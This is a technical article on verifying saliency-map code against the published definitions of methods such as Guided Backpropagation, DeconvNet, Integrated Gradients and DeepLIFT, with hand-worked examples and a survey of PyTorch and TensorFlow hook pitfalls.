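# Checking Saliency-Map Implementations Against Their Published Definitions

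## Saliency maps, their published definitions and their code

A saliency map, or attribution map, is an array of scores for how important each element or region of an input is to one chosen output of a neural network. People mostly use these maps on images and draw the scores as a heat map over the picture. For example, if a network grades eye disease from a photograph of the retina, a saliency map can show which spots raised the grade, and a specialist can check whether those spots are lesions.

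Each method's paper defines it with equations and stated conditions. Most users call a library or copy a few dozen lines of someone else's code instead of programming the equations themselves. That code can differ from the paper without producing an error message, because a plotting routine will turn almost any array of numbers into a plausible heat map.

### From a photograph to a gradient

VGG-16 is a widely used image classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* runs it on a picture of a dog sitting behind a book, and the network's top prediction is "greyhound", with a probability of 35%.

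That answer comes from the forward pass. The image enters as 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, 150,528 numbers in all. Convolutional layers slide small filters across it, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responded at each place. After each of these layers comes a ReLU, a function that passes positive values on and sets negative values to zero. The last layer produces one number per category, the logit or class score $S_c$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

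$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

The backward pass starts from one output and applies the chain rule layer by layer, back toward the input. Each layer receives a value from the output side, called the upstream signal, multiplies it by the layer's own derivative, and passes the result to the layer below. Training uses this procedure to determine how to change the weights. A saliency method keeps the weights fixed and carries the derivatives back to the pixels or to an intermediate layer.

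The simplest such method, the plain gradient map, goes back to Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They start from a linear classifier, $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$, where the size of each weight shows directly how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image $I_0$ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function, whose weights are the derivatives

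$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

For a colour image this yields three derivatives per pixel. Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest magnitude among them, so that the map at row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left|w_{(i,j,k)}\right|$$

with $k$ running over the colour channels. At a ReLU with input $X_n$ and output $X_{n+1}$, the derivative of the chosen output $f$ follows the rule

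$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial X_n} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial X_{n+1}}\,\mathbf{1}(X_n > 0),$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The ReLU acts as a gate: the upstream signal gets through only where the forward pass found a positive input.

This method's name is one source of confusion. The textbook chapter calls it Vanilla Gradient, and some libraries call it "Saliency", although every method discussed here produces a saliency map.

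### What the code has to settle

The formula for $M_{ij}$ almost completely defines the plain gradient map, but across gradient-based methods in general, a programmer has to decide eight things before computing a map.

1. The output to explain. This means a class, and also a quantity: the logit or the probability. The plain gradient code in MONAI, a library for medical imaging, takes the class with the highest logit unless the user names another. The textbook chapter's octopus photograph, which VGG-16 labels "eel" with a probability of 70%, would under that default get a map for "eel".

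2. The layer at which the backward pass stops. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020), in *Captum*, describe a library for the PyTorch framework that can attribute an output to the input pixels or to the neurons of a hidden layer. Grad-CAM, a method that weights a layer's feature maps by their averaged gradients, needs such a layer, usually the last convolutional one. In VGG-16 the feature maps there are 14 × 14.

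3. The backward rule. Suppose four ReLU inputs are 1, 0, −1 and −10, and the upstream signals are 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1. The plain gradient passes down 0.4, 0, 0, 0. DeconvNet, a method by Zeiler and Fergus that gates on the sign of the upstream signal instead, passes down 0.4, 1.1, 0, 0. (Guided Backpropagation applies both gates.)

4. The baseline. Some methods score an input relative to a reference that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The plain gradient needs none. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, treat the baseline as a free setting and show that the map changes with it. They also shift the pixel values of handwritten digits from the range [0, 1] to [−1, 0] and adjust the network's biases so that its predictions stay the same. An all-zero baseline is black in the first encoding and white in the second,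 and the attributions differ accordingly.

5. The reduction over colour channels. Let one pixel have the derivatives 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1, and another 0.5 in all three channels. By the largest magnitude the first pixel wins, 0.7 to 0.5. By the mean magnitude it loses, 0.33 to 0.5.

6. The treatment of sign. The order of operations matters here: code that takes the maximum over channels first and the absolute value afterwards gives the first pixel 0.2, because the −0.7 has already dropped out.

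7. The upsampling. A 14 × 14 map has to grow by a factor of 16 in each direction before it covers the photograph. Bilinear interpolation gives smooth blobs, and nearest-neighbour copying gives squares.

8. The scaling. Most code stretches each map to the interval [0, 1] for display. Two maps that differ by a constant factor of 50 then look identical, and any meaning that the sum of the scores had is gone.

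Libraries that offer the same method handle these points differently. Captum's Saliency class returns the absolute gradient for each input element by default, which gives three values per pixel for a colour image. Xplique, another explanation library, also takes the maximum over the channels and describes this as "faithful to the original method", which is accurate for images. Captum also handles text and tables, which have no colour channels, so it makes sense for Captum to leave the last step to the user. But a user who averages the three values gets a different map from the one in the 2013 paper, and readers can't tell this from a plot labelled "saliency".

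### Errors, variants and rounding

Here, code is correct if it returns the array given by the published definition for every network and input that meet the stated conditions. When the code returns a different array, the cause may be an error, a deliberate change or the machine's arithmetic.

An implementation error is an undeclared departure from the published definition that changes the map. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, found a likely example in Captum's version of DeepLIFT, a method that compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a baseline. They built a small classifier by hand in which some inputs add the same constant to every logit. The softmax cancels this constant, so these inputs cannot affect the prediction and should receive no credit, but Captum's code gave them substantial credit. The DeepLIFT paper recommends a normalisation step when explaining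 the logits, but Captum applied it when explaining the softmax outputs and omitted it for the logits. Applying the step as the paper recommends reduced the error to zero.

A declared variant also departs from the published definition, but the paper discloses the departure. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) presents maps made with what it calls "a variant of Guided Backpropagation" and gives the rule, which is ordinary backpropagation except that negative derivatives are set to zero before each step to the layer below. That rule gives readers enough detail to reproduce the maps, which the word "variant" alone would not.

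Rounding differences come from the finite precision of computer arithmetic. In 32-bit numbers, $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0, while $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ gives 1, because the format cannot represent $10^8 + 1$ exactly. Two graphics cards that add the same products in a different order will therefore disagree slightly, usually in the last digits. The disagreement can be larger when the input to a ReLU is almost exactly zero. If one machine computes $10^{-9}$ and the other $-10^{-9}$, the ReLU's derivative is 1 on the first and 0 on the second. A few deviating pixels therefore need not mean a bug. Repeating the computation in 64-bit precision usually shows whether there is one, because rounding differences shrink while differences caused by a bug remain.

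The size of a disagreement between implementations also helps show whether rounding caused it. Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues (2026), in *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification*, explained a network that detects a heart condition from electrocardiograms. They ran Integrated Gradients, a method that averages gradients along the straight line from a baseline to the input, in two libraries, with the same all-zero baseline and the same 50 steps. Over 443 recordings, the mean rank correlation between the two sets of maps was −0.14, and no recording had a correlation above 0.5. Four other methods, including the plain gradient, gave identical results across the frameworks they compared. Rounding is unlikely to explain this pattern. Peter and colleagues do not identify the cause, so one library may be wrong, or both may follow some reading of the definition.

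### When the sources disagree

A saliency method can have up to four candidate definitions (the paper's equation, its prose, its authors' code and the default of a popular library), and they don't always agree.

The equation is exact, public and fixed, so anyone can check code against it years later, in any programming language. But it can leave out steps. The formula for $M_{ij}$ describes a single backward pass, while Simonyan and colleagues made their published figures by averaging ten maps, computed on ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image. Code that follows the formula exactly will therefore not reproduce the figures. Equations can also be copied wrongly. Kindermans and colleagues restate Integrated Gradients as a sum over points on the line and leave out the division by the number of points. Code that implements this sum with 50 points gives scores 50 times too large, and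 scaling them to [0, 1] hides the mistake.

The conditions for applying a method are usually in the paper's prose, including which output to explain, what counts as a sensible baseline, and when an extra step applies. The ten crops and DeepLIFT's normalisation are both described there. Mistakes also survive in prose because nobody runs it. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced Integrated Gradients, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) advise readers whose approximation is too coarse to "increase the step-size m". In their equation, $m$ is the number of steps, and larger steps would make the approximation coarser.

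The textbook chapter's prose contradicts its equations in two places. It introduces the plain gradient as the gradient of the loss function, but its equation differentiates the class score. With the usual classification loss, $-\log P_c$, the gradient of the loss is a mixture of the gradients of all 1,000 classes, in which the greyhound term has the wrong sign. The chapter also describes the ReLU gate as open where the activation is "positive or zero", but its formula and worked example require a positive value. This difference matters because many programs test the ReLU's output instead of its input. With the strict condition, that makes no difference, because the output is positive exactly when the input is. But the output is never negative, so with "positive or zero" the gate never closes and the backward pass omits the ReLU.

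The authors' code has the advantage of having produced the published results, with all the small decisions that the paper leaves out. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) reimplemented every method in a single code base, compared these versions with the public ones released by the methods' authors, and then ran its experiments with the public ones. This is a sensible way to keep one's own mistakes out of a comparison, but it doesn't make the released code correct. If the authors' program defined the method, a bug in it would be part of the method, and every later fix would change the method's definition.

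The library default has the weakest claim to define a method, but it matters most in practice because it is what most people run. A shared default makes results comparable between groups, and a popular library has thousands of users who might notice a fault. But defaults often reflect engineering decisions. For one path-based method, Captum's *Layer Attribution* documentation lists 50 steps and Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which spaces sample points unevenly for better accuracy. Sundararajan and colleagues give a plain sum over evenly spaced points. Both approximate an integral and converge as the number of steps grows, so the default is a legitimate choice here. However, a user who reports only "Integrated Gradients" leaves out the quadrature rule and the number of steps.

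On balance, the equation should take priority, read together with the conditions stated in the paper. Where the two conflict, a property proved in the paper can often settle the question. For example, Integrated Gradients attributions must sum to exactly the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. "Increase the number of steps" is consistent with this property, but "increase the step-size" is not. Where the paper is silent, the authors' code fills the gap. A library default does not, but anyone who relies on one should name it and its version. Some cases remain hard, such as DeepLIFT's normalisation, which the paper only recommends, so code without it is arguably incomplete rather than wrong. Code that applies it to the opposite output is harder to defend.

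### Three questions about one map

For the photograph of the dog and the book, the textbook chapter also shows a Grad-CAM map. It highlights only the area of the book, which the chapter says makes no sense for a "greyhound" prediction. There are at least three possible explanations, and inspecting the heat map further will not distinguish between them. The code might not compute Grad-CAM. The code might compute Grad-CAM correctly, but Grad-CAM might misrepresent what VGG-16 computed. Or the map might be right and the network did respond to the book, which would be a discovery about the network.

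One can check whether code follows a published definition by comparing the program with the paper, without knowing how the network reaches its decisions. Whether the method reflects the network is a separate question, called faithfulness, and correct code can still produce an unfaithful map. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and $x$ must be responsible because it is the only input. But the function is flat beyond $x = 1$, so the derivative at $x = 2$ is zero, and a correctly implemented gradient map gives $x$ no importance there.

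Faithfulness is also much harder to measure. The position paper *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a benchmark of 17 methods and 20 metrics, in 7,560 combinations, in which conflicting metrics led to unreliable rankings. Sundararajan and colleagues had earlier faced the same difficulty, as they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a flaw in the method from a flaw in the network or the effect of unnatural test images. Faulty code is another possible cause of poor results, and the only one that a programmer can rule out beforehand. Tests such as parameter randomisation, which replaces trained weights with random ones and measures how much the map changes, assume that the code is correct.

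Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, discuss two user studies of saliency maps. Chandrasekaran and colleagues gave people maps from a network that answers questions about pictures, and the maps did not help them predict its answers. Alqaraawi and colleagues found a weak improvement in a similar task with new images. Leavitt and Morcos also warn that gradient-based maps tend to emphasise edges, which people find meaningful, so a map can look convincing even if it has little to do with the network.

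In the electrocardiogram comparison, Peter and colleagues print two Integrated Gradients maps, only one of which highlights the M-shaped wave by which cardiologists recognise the condition. The definition doesn't require a map to highlight what cardiologists look for, so this difference doesn't establish which library has the correct code. The network may have relied on something other than the M, in which case the other map would be the accurate one. A better test of the code would be to add up each map's scores and compare the total with the change in the network's output.

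### Implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs, however different their internal structure. Their axiom of implementation invariance requires a method to give identical attributions for any two such networks. "Implementation" here means the way a network computes its function, not the code that produces the saliency map.

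Their example is a pair of tiny networks with two inputs:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$
$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

When $x_1$ is at least 1, the two inner expressions are equal. When $x_1$ is less than 1, neither inner expression is positive, so both networks output 0. So $f$ and $g$ are the same function. At $(3, 1)$, both output 1 and have the gradient $(1, -1)$. Integrated Gradients with baseline $(0, 0)$ gives $(1.5, -0.5)$ for both.

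DeepLIFT fails the axiom. At each ReLU, it replaces the derivative with the change in output divided by the change in input between the baseline and the actual image. In $f$, the input of the outer ReLU goes from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, a ratio of ½. The inner terms change by 3 and −1, so the attributions are $(1.5, -0.5)$. In $g$, the input of the outer ReLU goes from 0 to 1 and the ratio is 1. The inner terms change by 2 and −1, so the attributions are $(2, -1)$. The attributions differ because ratios of finite differences, unlike derivatives, do not in general obey the chain rule, so the result can depend on the intermediate steps. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists layer-wise relevance propagation, which redistributes the output score backwards through the layers, as another method that fails the axiom. It lists SmoothGrad,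 which averages maps over noisy copies of the image, as one that satisfies it.

The condition "for all inputs" is essential. Leavitt and Morcos describe equivalence more loosely, as identical behaviour across a dataset. Under that reading even the plain gradient fails, because two networks can agree on every image in the dataset and still have different gradients at those images. In software, even functions that are equal for all inputs can be given different gradients at isolated points. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$ everywhere, so its derivative is 1, but with the gate $\mathbf{1}(X_n > 0)$ the backward pass returns 0 at $x = 0$.

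Someone checking code can use the axiom to test a program for the plain gradient. If they rewrite the network into an equivalent form, the program should return the same map, apart from such isolated points. If it doesn't, the program is wrong. The same test would reject a correct DeepLIFT program, which has to return $(1.5, -0.5)$ for $f$ and $(2, -1)$ for $g$. Passing the test doesn't prove much, since a program that returned zeros for every image would also pass.

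## Guided Backpropagation: the definition and how code departs from it

Guided Backpropagation is an ordinary backward pass with a stricter rule at the ReLUs. Each ReLU passes the upstream signal down only if both that signal and the ReLU's forward-pass input are positive. Otherwise it passes down zero. Every other layer uses its normal derivative.

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), a paper mainly about whether image classifiers need max-pooling layers, which shrink a feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small region. They trained networks that use only convolutions. To see what these networks had learned, they first tried DeconvNet, which gates on the sign of the upstream signal. DeconvNet gave no recognisable pictures for the higher layers, so they combined its gate with the gate of the plain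 gradient.

### The rule and its two relatives

The definition takes up one sentence. DeconvNet masks out (sets to zero) the entries where the "top gradient" is negative, backpropagation masks out those where the "bottom data" is negative, and Guided Backpropagation masks out "the values for which at least one of these values is negative". The top gradient is the upstream signal, and the bottom data is what entered the ReLU in the forward pass. For a ReLU with input $X_n$ and upstream signal $R_{n+1}$, the signal $R_n$ that goes to the layer below is

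$$\text{plain gradient:}\quad R_n = R_{n+1}\,\mathbf{1}(X_n > 0)$$
$$\text{DeconvNet:}\quad R_n = R_{n+1}\,\mathbf{1}(R_{n+1} > 0)$$
$$\text{Guided Backpropagation:}\quad R_n = R_{n+1}\,\mathbf{1}(X_n > 0)\,\mathbf{1}(R_{n+1} > 0)$$

Simonyan and colleagues had already written the rules for the plain gradient and DeconvNet in this form. They also showed that the two methods do the same thing at convolutional and max-pooling layers, so a programmer with a correct plain gradient only needs to change the ReLU rule.

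In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) presented DeconvNet as a way to reconstruct the input pattern that excited a given neuron, not as a modified gradient. The method keeps that neuron's activation, sets the others in its layer to zero, and goes down layer by layer in three steps. It first undoes the max-pooling by putting each value back where the maximum was, using positions (the "switches") recorded in the forward pass. It then applies a ReLU to the reconstructed signal, because the feature maps it should resemble are never negative. Finally, it filters the result with the transposed weights. Most libraries start from 1 instead of the neuron's activation, which only rescales the map by a positive constant.

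Springenberg and colleagues use the extra gate to block negative signals because these belong to neurons that lower the activation one wants to visualise. They note that neither DeconvNet nor Guided Backpropagation computes a true gradient, and call the result "an imputed version". A value of 4 in such a map therefore doesn't mean that the output rises four times as fast as the pixel.

"Striving for Simplicity" supports the method only with pictures. Its network had no switches, so the researchers replaced the strides with 2 × 2 max-pooling after training to compare the method fairly with DeconvNet. Guided Backpropagation gave equally sharp pictures with and without switches, while DeconvNet failed without them. Guided Backpropagation also gave cleaner pictures on a control, an existing network trained with max-pooling from the start. Sharpness is weak evidence that a map reflects the network,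 and other researchers later found that these maps barely change when random numbers replace the weights of the later layers.

Later descriptions of the three rules vary in accuracy. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) describe all three correctly in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, and their MATLAB library, FeatureVis, offers each as an option. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that standard backpropagation uses positive forward activations, then describes Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet as methods that "additionally suppress gradients of opposite sign". The word "additionally" is wrong for DeconvNet, which drops the forward gate, so anyone who programmed DeconvNet from that sentence would get Guided Backpropagation.

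### A network small enough to work by hand

A network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output is enough to distinguish these rules. The input is $x = (1, 2)$, the hidden units have weight rows $(1, 0)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ and no biases, and the output is $y = 4h_1 - h_2 + 3h_3$.

In the forward pass, the hidden units receive

$$z_1 = 1\cdot 1 + 0\cdot 2 = 1,\qquad z_2 = 1\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 2 = 3,\qquad z_3 = 1\cdot 1 - 1\cdot 2 = -1.$$

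The ReLU turns $(1, 3, -1)$ into $h = (1, 3, 0)$, and the output is $4 - 3 + 0 = 1$.

In the backward pass, the upstream signals at the ReLU are the output weights, $(4, -1, 3)$. The rule determines which of these pass through. The linear layer then multiplies each signal that passes by its unit's weight row and sums the results.

- The plain gradient blocks the 3, because the third unit had a negative input. The remaining $(4, -1, 0)$ gives $4(1,0) - 1(1,1) + 0(1,-1) = (3, -1)$.
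- DeconvNet blocks the −1 and lets the 3 through. The remaining $(4, 0, 3)$ gives $4(1,0) + 0(1,1) + 3(1,-1) = (7, -3)$.
- Guided Backpropagation blocks both. The remaining $(4, 0, 0)$ gives $4(1,0) = (4, 0)$.

A programmer might also read "suppress the negative gradients" as applying to the finished map, and so compute the plain gradient $(3, -1)$ and set its negative values to zero. This gives $(3, 0)$. The second component is right, but the first should be 4. It is 3 because the sum already includes the second unit's −1.

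The input $(2, 1)$ makes a useful second case. It gives $z = (2, 3, 1)$, so all three units are active.

| Rule | Signals after the ReLU at (1, 2) | Map at (1, 2) | Map at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 4, −1, 0 | (3, −1) | (6, −4) |
| DeconvNet | 4, 0, 3 | (7, −3) | (7, −3) |
| Guided Backpropagation | 4, 0, 0 | (4, 0) | (7, −3) |
| Plain gradient, clamped at the input | 4, −1, 0 | (3, 0) | (6, 0) |

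DeconvNet gives the same map for both inputs. In a network without max-pooling, its map depends on the image only through the size of the starting activation, which is consistent with its failure in the all-convolutional network. Guided Backpropagation agrees with DeconvNet at $(2, 1)$ because the forward gate blocks nothing there.

The second input also shows that a correct Guided Backpropagation map can contain negative numbers. A negative weight in the first layer can turn a positive signal negative, and no ReLU lies below that layer to clamp the result. If the raw map of a real photograph has no negative values, the code has probably clamped in the wrong place. Attaching the clamp to every layer instead of every ReLU is one way to make this mistake. The function a user settled on in the early forum thread *Query regarding register_backward_hook* clamps the gradient of whatever module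 it is attached to, so whether it is correct depends on the loop that attaches it. With a clamp on every layer, the small network gives the correct $(4, 0)$ at the first input but an incorrect $(7, 0)$ at the second.

The wording of the paper's definition leaves one gap, at exactly zero, because it blocks negative values and zero is not negative. TorchRay, a PyTorch library from Facebook, contains both readings. In *Source code for torchray.attribution.guided_backprop*, the documented formula requires $x > 0$, but the program blocks only inputs below zero. At $x = (1, 1)$ the third unit receives exactly 0, so the formula gives $(4, 0)$ and the program gives $(7, -3)$. Trained networks with biases rarely produce an exact zero, but a layer without biases outputs only zeros when given a black image.

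If the program also tests the ReLU's output instead of its input, the looser reading removes the forward gate, as it does for the plain gradient, and the code computes DeconvNet.

The paper also doesn't explain how to reduce three colour values to one score per pixel, since it shows the result as a colour picture. Captum returns all three signed values, while Xplique's *Guided Backpropagation* lists the mean over channels as the default. Under that default, a pixel whose positive and negative values cancel gets a score of zero.

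### Clamping grad_in or grad_out

PyTorch code usually changes the ReLU rule with a backward hook, a function that the framework calls during the backward pass and that can replace the gradient. The hook receives two gradients, often named `grad_in` and `grad_out` after the module's input and output in the forward pass. `grad_out` is the gradient with respect to the output, which is the upstream signal, and `grad_in` is the gradient with respect to the input, after the ReLU's own mask. In the three-unit network, `grad_out` is $(4, -1, 3)$ and `grad_in` is $(4, -1, 0)$.

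The Coders Kitchen tutorial *Guided Backpropagation with PyTorch and TensorFlow* clamps `grad_in`. A reader asked whether it should clamp `grad_out` instead, "as these are the gradients you want to pass to the next layer". The author replied that the function defines `grad_out` as the ReLU of `grad_in`. The code is right, but this explanation has the direction backwards.

Mathematically the choice makes no difference. The mask $m$ of a ReLU is 0 or 1, and for any upstream signal $g$

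$$\max(0,\; m\,g) = m\,\max(0,\; g).$$

If $m$ is 1, both sides are $\max(0, g)$, and if $m$ is 0, both are 0. In the example, masking first gives $(4, -1, 0)$, which clamping changes to $(4, 0, 0)$. Clamping first gives $(4, 0, 3)$, which masking also changes to $(4, 0, 0)$. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) clamps first, writing the rule as the ReLU's derivative times the positive part of the upstream signal. Captum's code masks first, which is equally correct.

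In PyTorch, an ordinary backward hook runs after the ReLU's own backward step, and its return value replaces `grad_in`, according to the PyTorch docstring reproduced in Deepchecks, a library for testing models. A hook that returns a clamped `grad_out` therefore discards the ReLU's mask. It passes down $(4, 0, 3)$ and produces DeconvNet's map, $(7, -3)$. Captum's Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet classes share one hook, and a single setting determines whether it clamps `grad_in` or `grad_out`.

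A programmer can also clamp `grad_out` in a pre-hook, which runs before the ReLU's backward step. According to PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register module full backward pre hook*, the value the pre-hook returns replaces `grad_out` in later computations, so the mask still applies. The tutorial's reader was therefore right about the mathematics, but making that change in the tutorial's one line of code would have produced a different method.

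### ReLUs that the code never reaches

PyTorch has two forms of ReLU. `nn.ReLU` is a module, an object that belongs to the model and can carry hooks. `nn.functional.relu` is a function called in the model's forward code, so a loop over the model's modules will not find it. Captum attaches its hook only to `nn.ReLU` modules, and its developers warn in the documentation that with the functional form "gradients are not overridden appropriately".

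If all ReLUs in a network are functional, no hook runs and the result is the plain gradient, $(3, -1)$ in the example. Captum prints a message that it is setting hooks on ReLU activations whether or not it finds any. The problem is easy to detect because the "guided" map and the signed plain gradient are identical to the last digit.

The error is harder to notice in networks that mix the two forms, because the map differs from the plain gradient and looks roughly as expected. DenseNet in torchvision, PyTorch's collection of ready-made image models, is one such network. Its blocks contain `nn.ReLU` modules, but the last ReLU before the classifier is a function call. The Coders Kitchen tutorial uses a 201-layer DenseNet and hooks only modules, so negative signals get through at that last ReLU. The tutorial's PyTorch map is therefore slightly wrong, and a reader couldn't tell from the picture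 of the lion.

The TensorFlow half of the same tutorial has a related limit. The code searches the layers for activations equal to `tf.keras.activations.relu` and replaces them with a version that has the guided rule. Coders Kitchen point out that TensorFlow has other ReLUs, including `tf.nn.relu` and the layer `tf.keras.layers.ReLU`, and that readers may need to adapt the condition. Otherwise, some ReLUs in the resulting map follow the guided rule and others the ordinary one. The loop also covers only the top level of the model, so it misses ReLUs in a model nested inside another as a single layer. It prints a line for every replacement, so readers can quickly check for missed ReLUs by comparing the number of lines with the number of ReLUs in the architecture. In PyTorch, they can count how often the hook runs during one backward pass and compare that with the number of ReLU nodes in the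 computation graph.

SignXAI, another open-source explanation library, has a ReLU rule that is correct and strict at zero, but its `guided_backprop` function doesn't apply that rule. The function runs an ordinary backward pass and relies on the caller to have swapped the ReLUs beforehand, which the library's `GuidedBackprop` class does. Calling the function on an unmodified model returns the plain gradient, mislabeled as guided backpropagation.

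Compilation with `torch.compile`, which translates a model into faster code, is a newer reason that hooks can fail. According to PyTorch's documentation, the compiled model does not check by default whether hooks have changed since compilation, because checking would slow it down. A hook added later may therefore have no effect, and a hook removed later may keep running. A note on the same page leaves open whether backward hooks work under compilation at all. It seems safest to compute these maps on the uncompiled model.

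### One ReLU module for every layer

A user in the PyTorch forum thread *Guided backprop* had a model with functional ReLUs and wanted to replace them all with calls to a single `nn.ReLU` module. Would reusing one module be a problem? The user thought not, but did not know how to find out. The replies shown contain no answer, only someone else with the same problem. (The posted code could not have run anyway, because it registers a tuple where PyTorch needs a function.)

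A hook that only clamps `grad_in` works correctly even when a module is reused. PyTorch calls the hook once for each use, with the gradients for that use. The ReLU mask has already been applied to `grad_in`, so the hook doesn't need to store anything.

Reusing a module causes errors if the code stores the forward activations on it and builds the mask from them in the backward pass, as some programs do, because each call overwrites the activations from the previous one. Suppose that in a deeper network the first call receives our $(1, 3, -1)$ and the last call receives $(-2, 1, 5)$. The stored mask is then $(0, 1, 1)$ for both. If the signals $(4, -1, 3)$ arrive at the first layer and the code multiplies their positive part by this mask, it removes the 4 and keeps the 3, so the result is $(3, -3)$ instead of $(4, 0)$. The program usually stops with a shape error if the layers have different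 sizes, but layers of the same size raise no such error.

Programs that replace modules instead of hooking them can also fail when the same module appears more than once. SignXAI's replacement routine goes through each module's children with PyTorch's `named_children`, which lists an object only once even if it appears under two names. In a sequence such as linear, ReLU, linear, ReLU, where both ReLUs are the same object, the routine replaces the first occurrence and leaves the second unchanged.

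Giving each layer its own `nn.ReLU` avoids all of this. It costs no memory worth mentioning, because a ReLU has no weights.

### In-place ReLUs

Many ready-made models create their ReLUs with `inplace=True`, which saves memory by writing the output over the input. This conflicts with PyTorch's current backward hooks. When a module has one, its forward function receives a view of each input, which shares memory with the original, and overwriting that view interferes with the record PyTorch needs for the backward pass.

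The consequence depends on the PyTorch version. In the forum thread *Getting this warning; Output 0 of BackwardHookFunctionBackward is a view*, a user with version 1.8.1 saw a warning that this combination was "leading to incorrect gradients", but the program kept running. In *Get RuntimeError when using `register_full_backward_hook`*, a user with version 1.10 hooked a ReLU of VGG-16 and the program stopped with an error. The error is the better outcome. Wrong maps are most likely to go unnoticed in old notebooks that pin an old version and suppress warnings.

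A later poster in the 1.8.1 thread looped over the model's layers and wrote `layer = nn.ReLU(inplace=False)` for each ReLU, but reported that the ReLUs were still in-place. That line makes the loop variable point to a new ReLU and leaves the model unchanged. Another poster, who was using Captum's Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, reported fixing the problem by editing the code that builds the network so that every ReLU has the setting turned off. It is simpler to write `layer.inplace = False` in the loop, which changes the existing object. The network doesn't need retraining, because the function it computes stays the same. Functional calls with `inplace=True` still require an edit to the model's source code.

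### Older hook semantics

Most tutorials for this method, including Coders Kitchen's, use `register_backward_hook`, which is now a legacy function in PyTorch. PyTorch records each forward pass as a graph of elementary operations. *PyTorch hooks Part 2*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum, explains that a legacy hook is attached only to the last operation that produced the module's output. The hook gets the right gradients if the module consists of one operation, but if it consists of several, `grad_in` contains the gradients for the last operation's input, which may have little to do with the module's input.

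The tutorials' hooks are correct because each attaches to an `nn.ReLU`, which is a single operation. A hook on a larger block can produce the wrong map. Suppose a programmer puts the three-unit network's hidden layer and its ReLU into one block and attaches the clamp to the block. The legacy hook clamps $(4, -1, 0)$ at the ReLU and gives the correct map, $(4, 0)$, but only because the ReLU comes last in the block. If a colleague then switches to `register_full_backward_hook` because of the deprecation warning, the new hook clamps the gradient at the block's own input, as documented. The map becomes $(3, 0)$, which is wrong.

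The warning, which a user posted in *Register_full_backward_hook returns None*, appears only for modules with several operations and includes the sentence "This hook will be missing some grad_input." In Guided Backpropagation code, it is a sign that the hook is on something other than a ReLU. Moving the hook to the ReLU modules and using the full version there fixes the problem. Legacy hooks also tolerate in-place ReLUs, because they attach to the graph and don't create views, so anyone who updates an old notebook should expect to deal with both the hooks and the in-place ReLUs.

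### Modified models that leak into later maps

Hooks and replaced ReLUs stay on the model until someone removes them, and until then every gradient from that model is a guided one. In the example, a user who computes a Guided Backpropagation map and then a plain gradient gets $(4, 0)$ both times, even though the code for the plain gradient is correct. Integrated Gradients and any other gradient method would also give wrong results. Further training would go wrong too, because the hooks also change the gradients of the weights below each ReLU.

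Coders Kitchen's code neither removes the hooks in PyTorch nor restores the activations in TensorFlow. This is harmless in a tutorial that draws one map and ends, but not when a reader pastes the code into a notebook that compares methods. A notebook by particle1331, in *Appendix*, shows how an attempt at cleanup can fail. Its function for registering hooks stores each hook's removal handle in a temporary variable but never adds it to the list that the function returns, so the list is empty and code that loops through it removes no hooks.

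SignXAI tries to copy the model before swapping the ReLUs. It calls the model's class without arguments to build a new network, then loads the weights into it. If this fails, a catch-all clause uses the original model instead, with the comment "not ideal but will work as a fallback". In that case, the swap permanently changes the user's own model, and the program also switches that model to evaluation mode.

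Common ways of building a network trigger the fallback. The torchvision classes for ResNet and VGG require arguments, so calling them without any fails. Calling PyTorch's `nn.Sequential`, the simplest way to build a network, without arguments creates an empty container, and the weights can't be loaded into it. If the three-unit network is built that way, the leak changes its plain gradient from $(3, -1)$ to $(4, 0)$ when the `GuidedBackprop` object is created.

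Even when the copy succeeds, it can compute a different function from the original. The fresh network has the default settings of its class, and loading the weights restores only what PyTorch stores with them. If the user had built the original with a different stride, for example, the weights would still fit, but the copy would use the default stride. Python's `copy.deepcopy` also duplicates the settings and would be a better choice in both situations.

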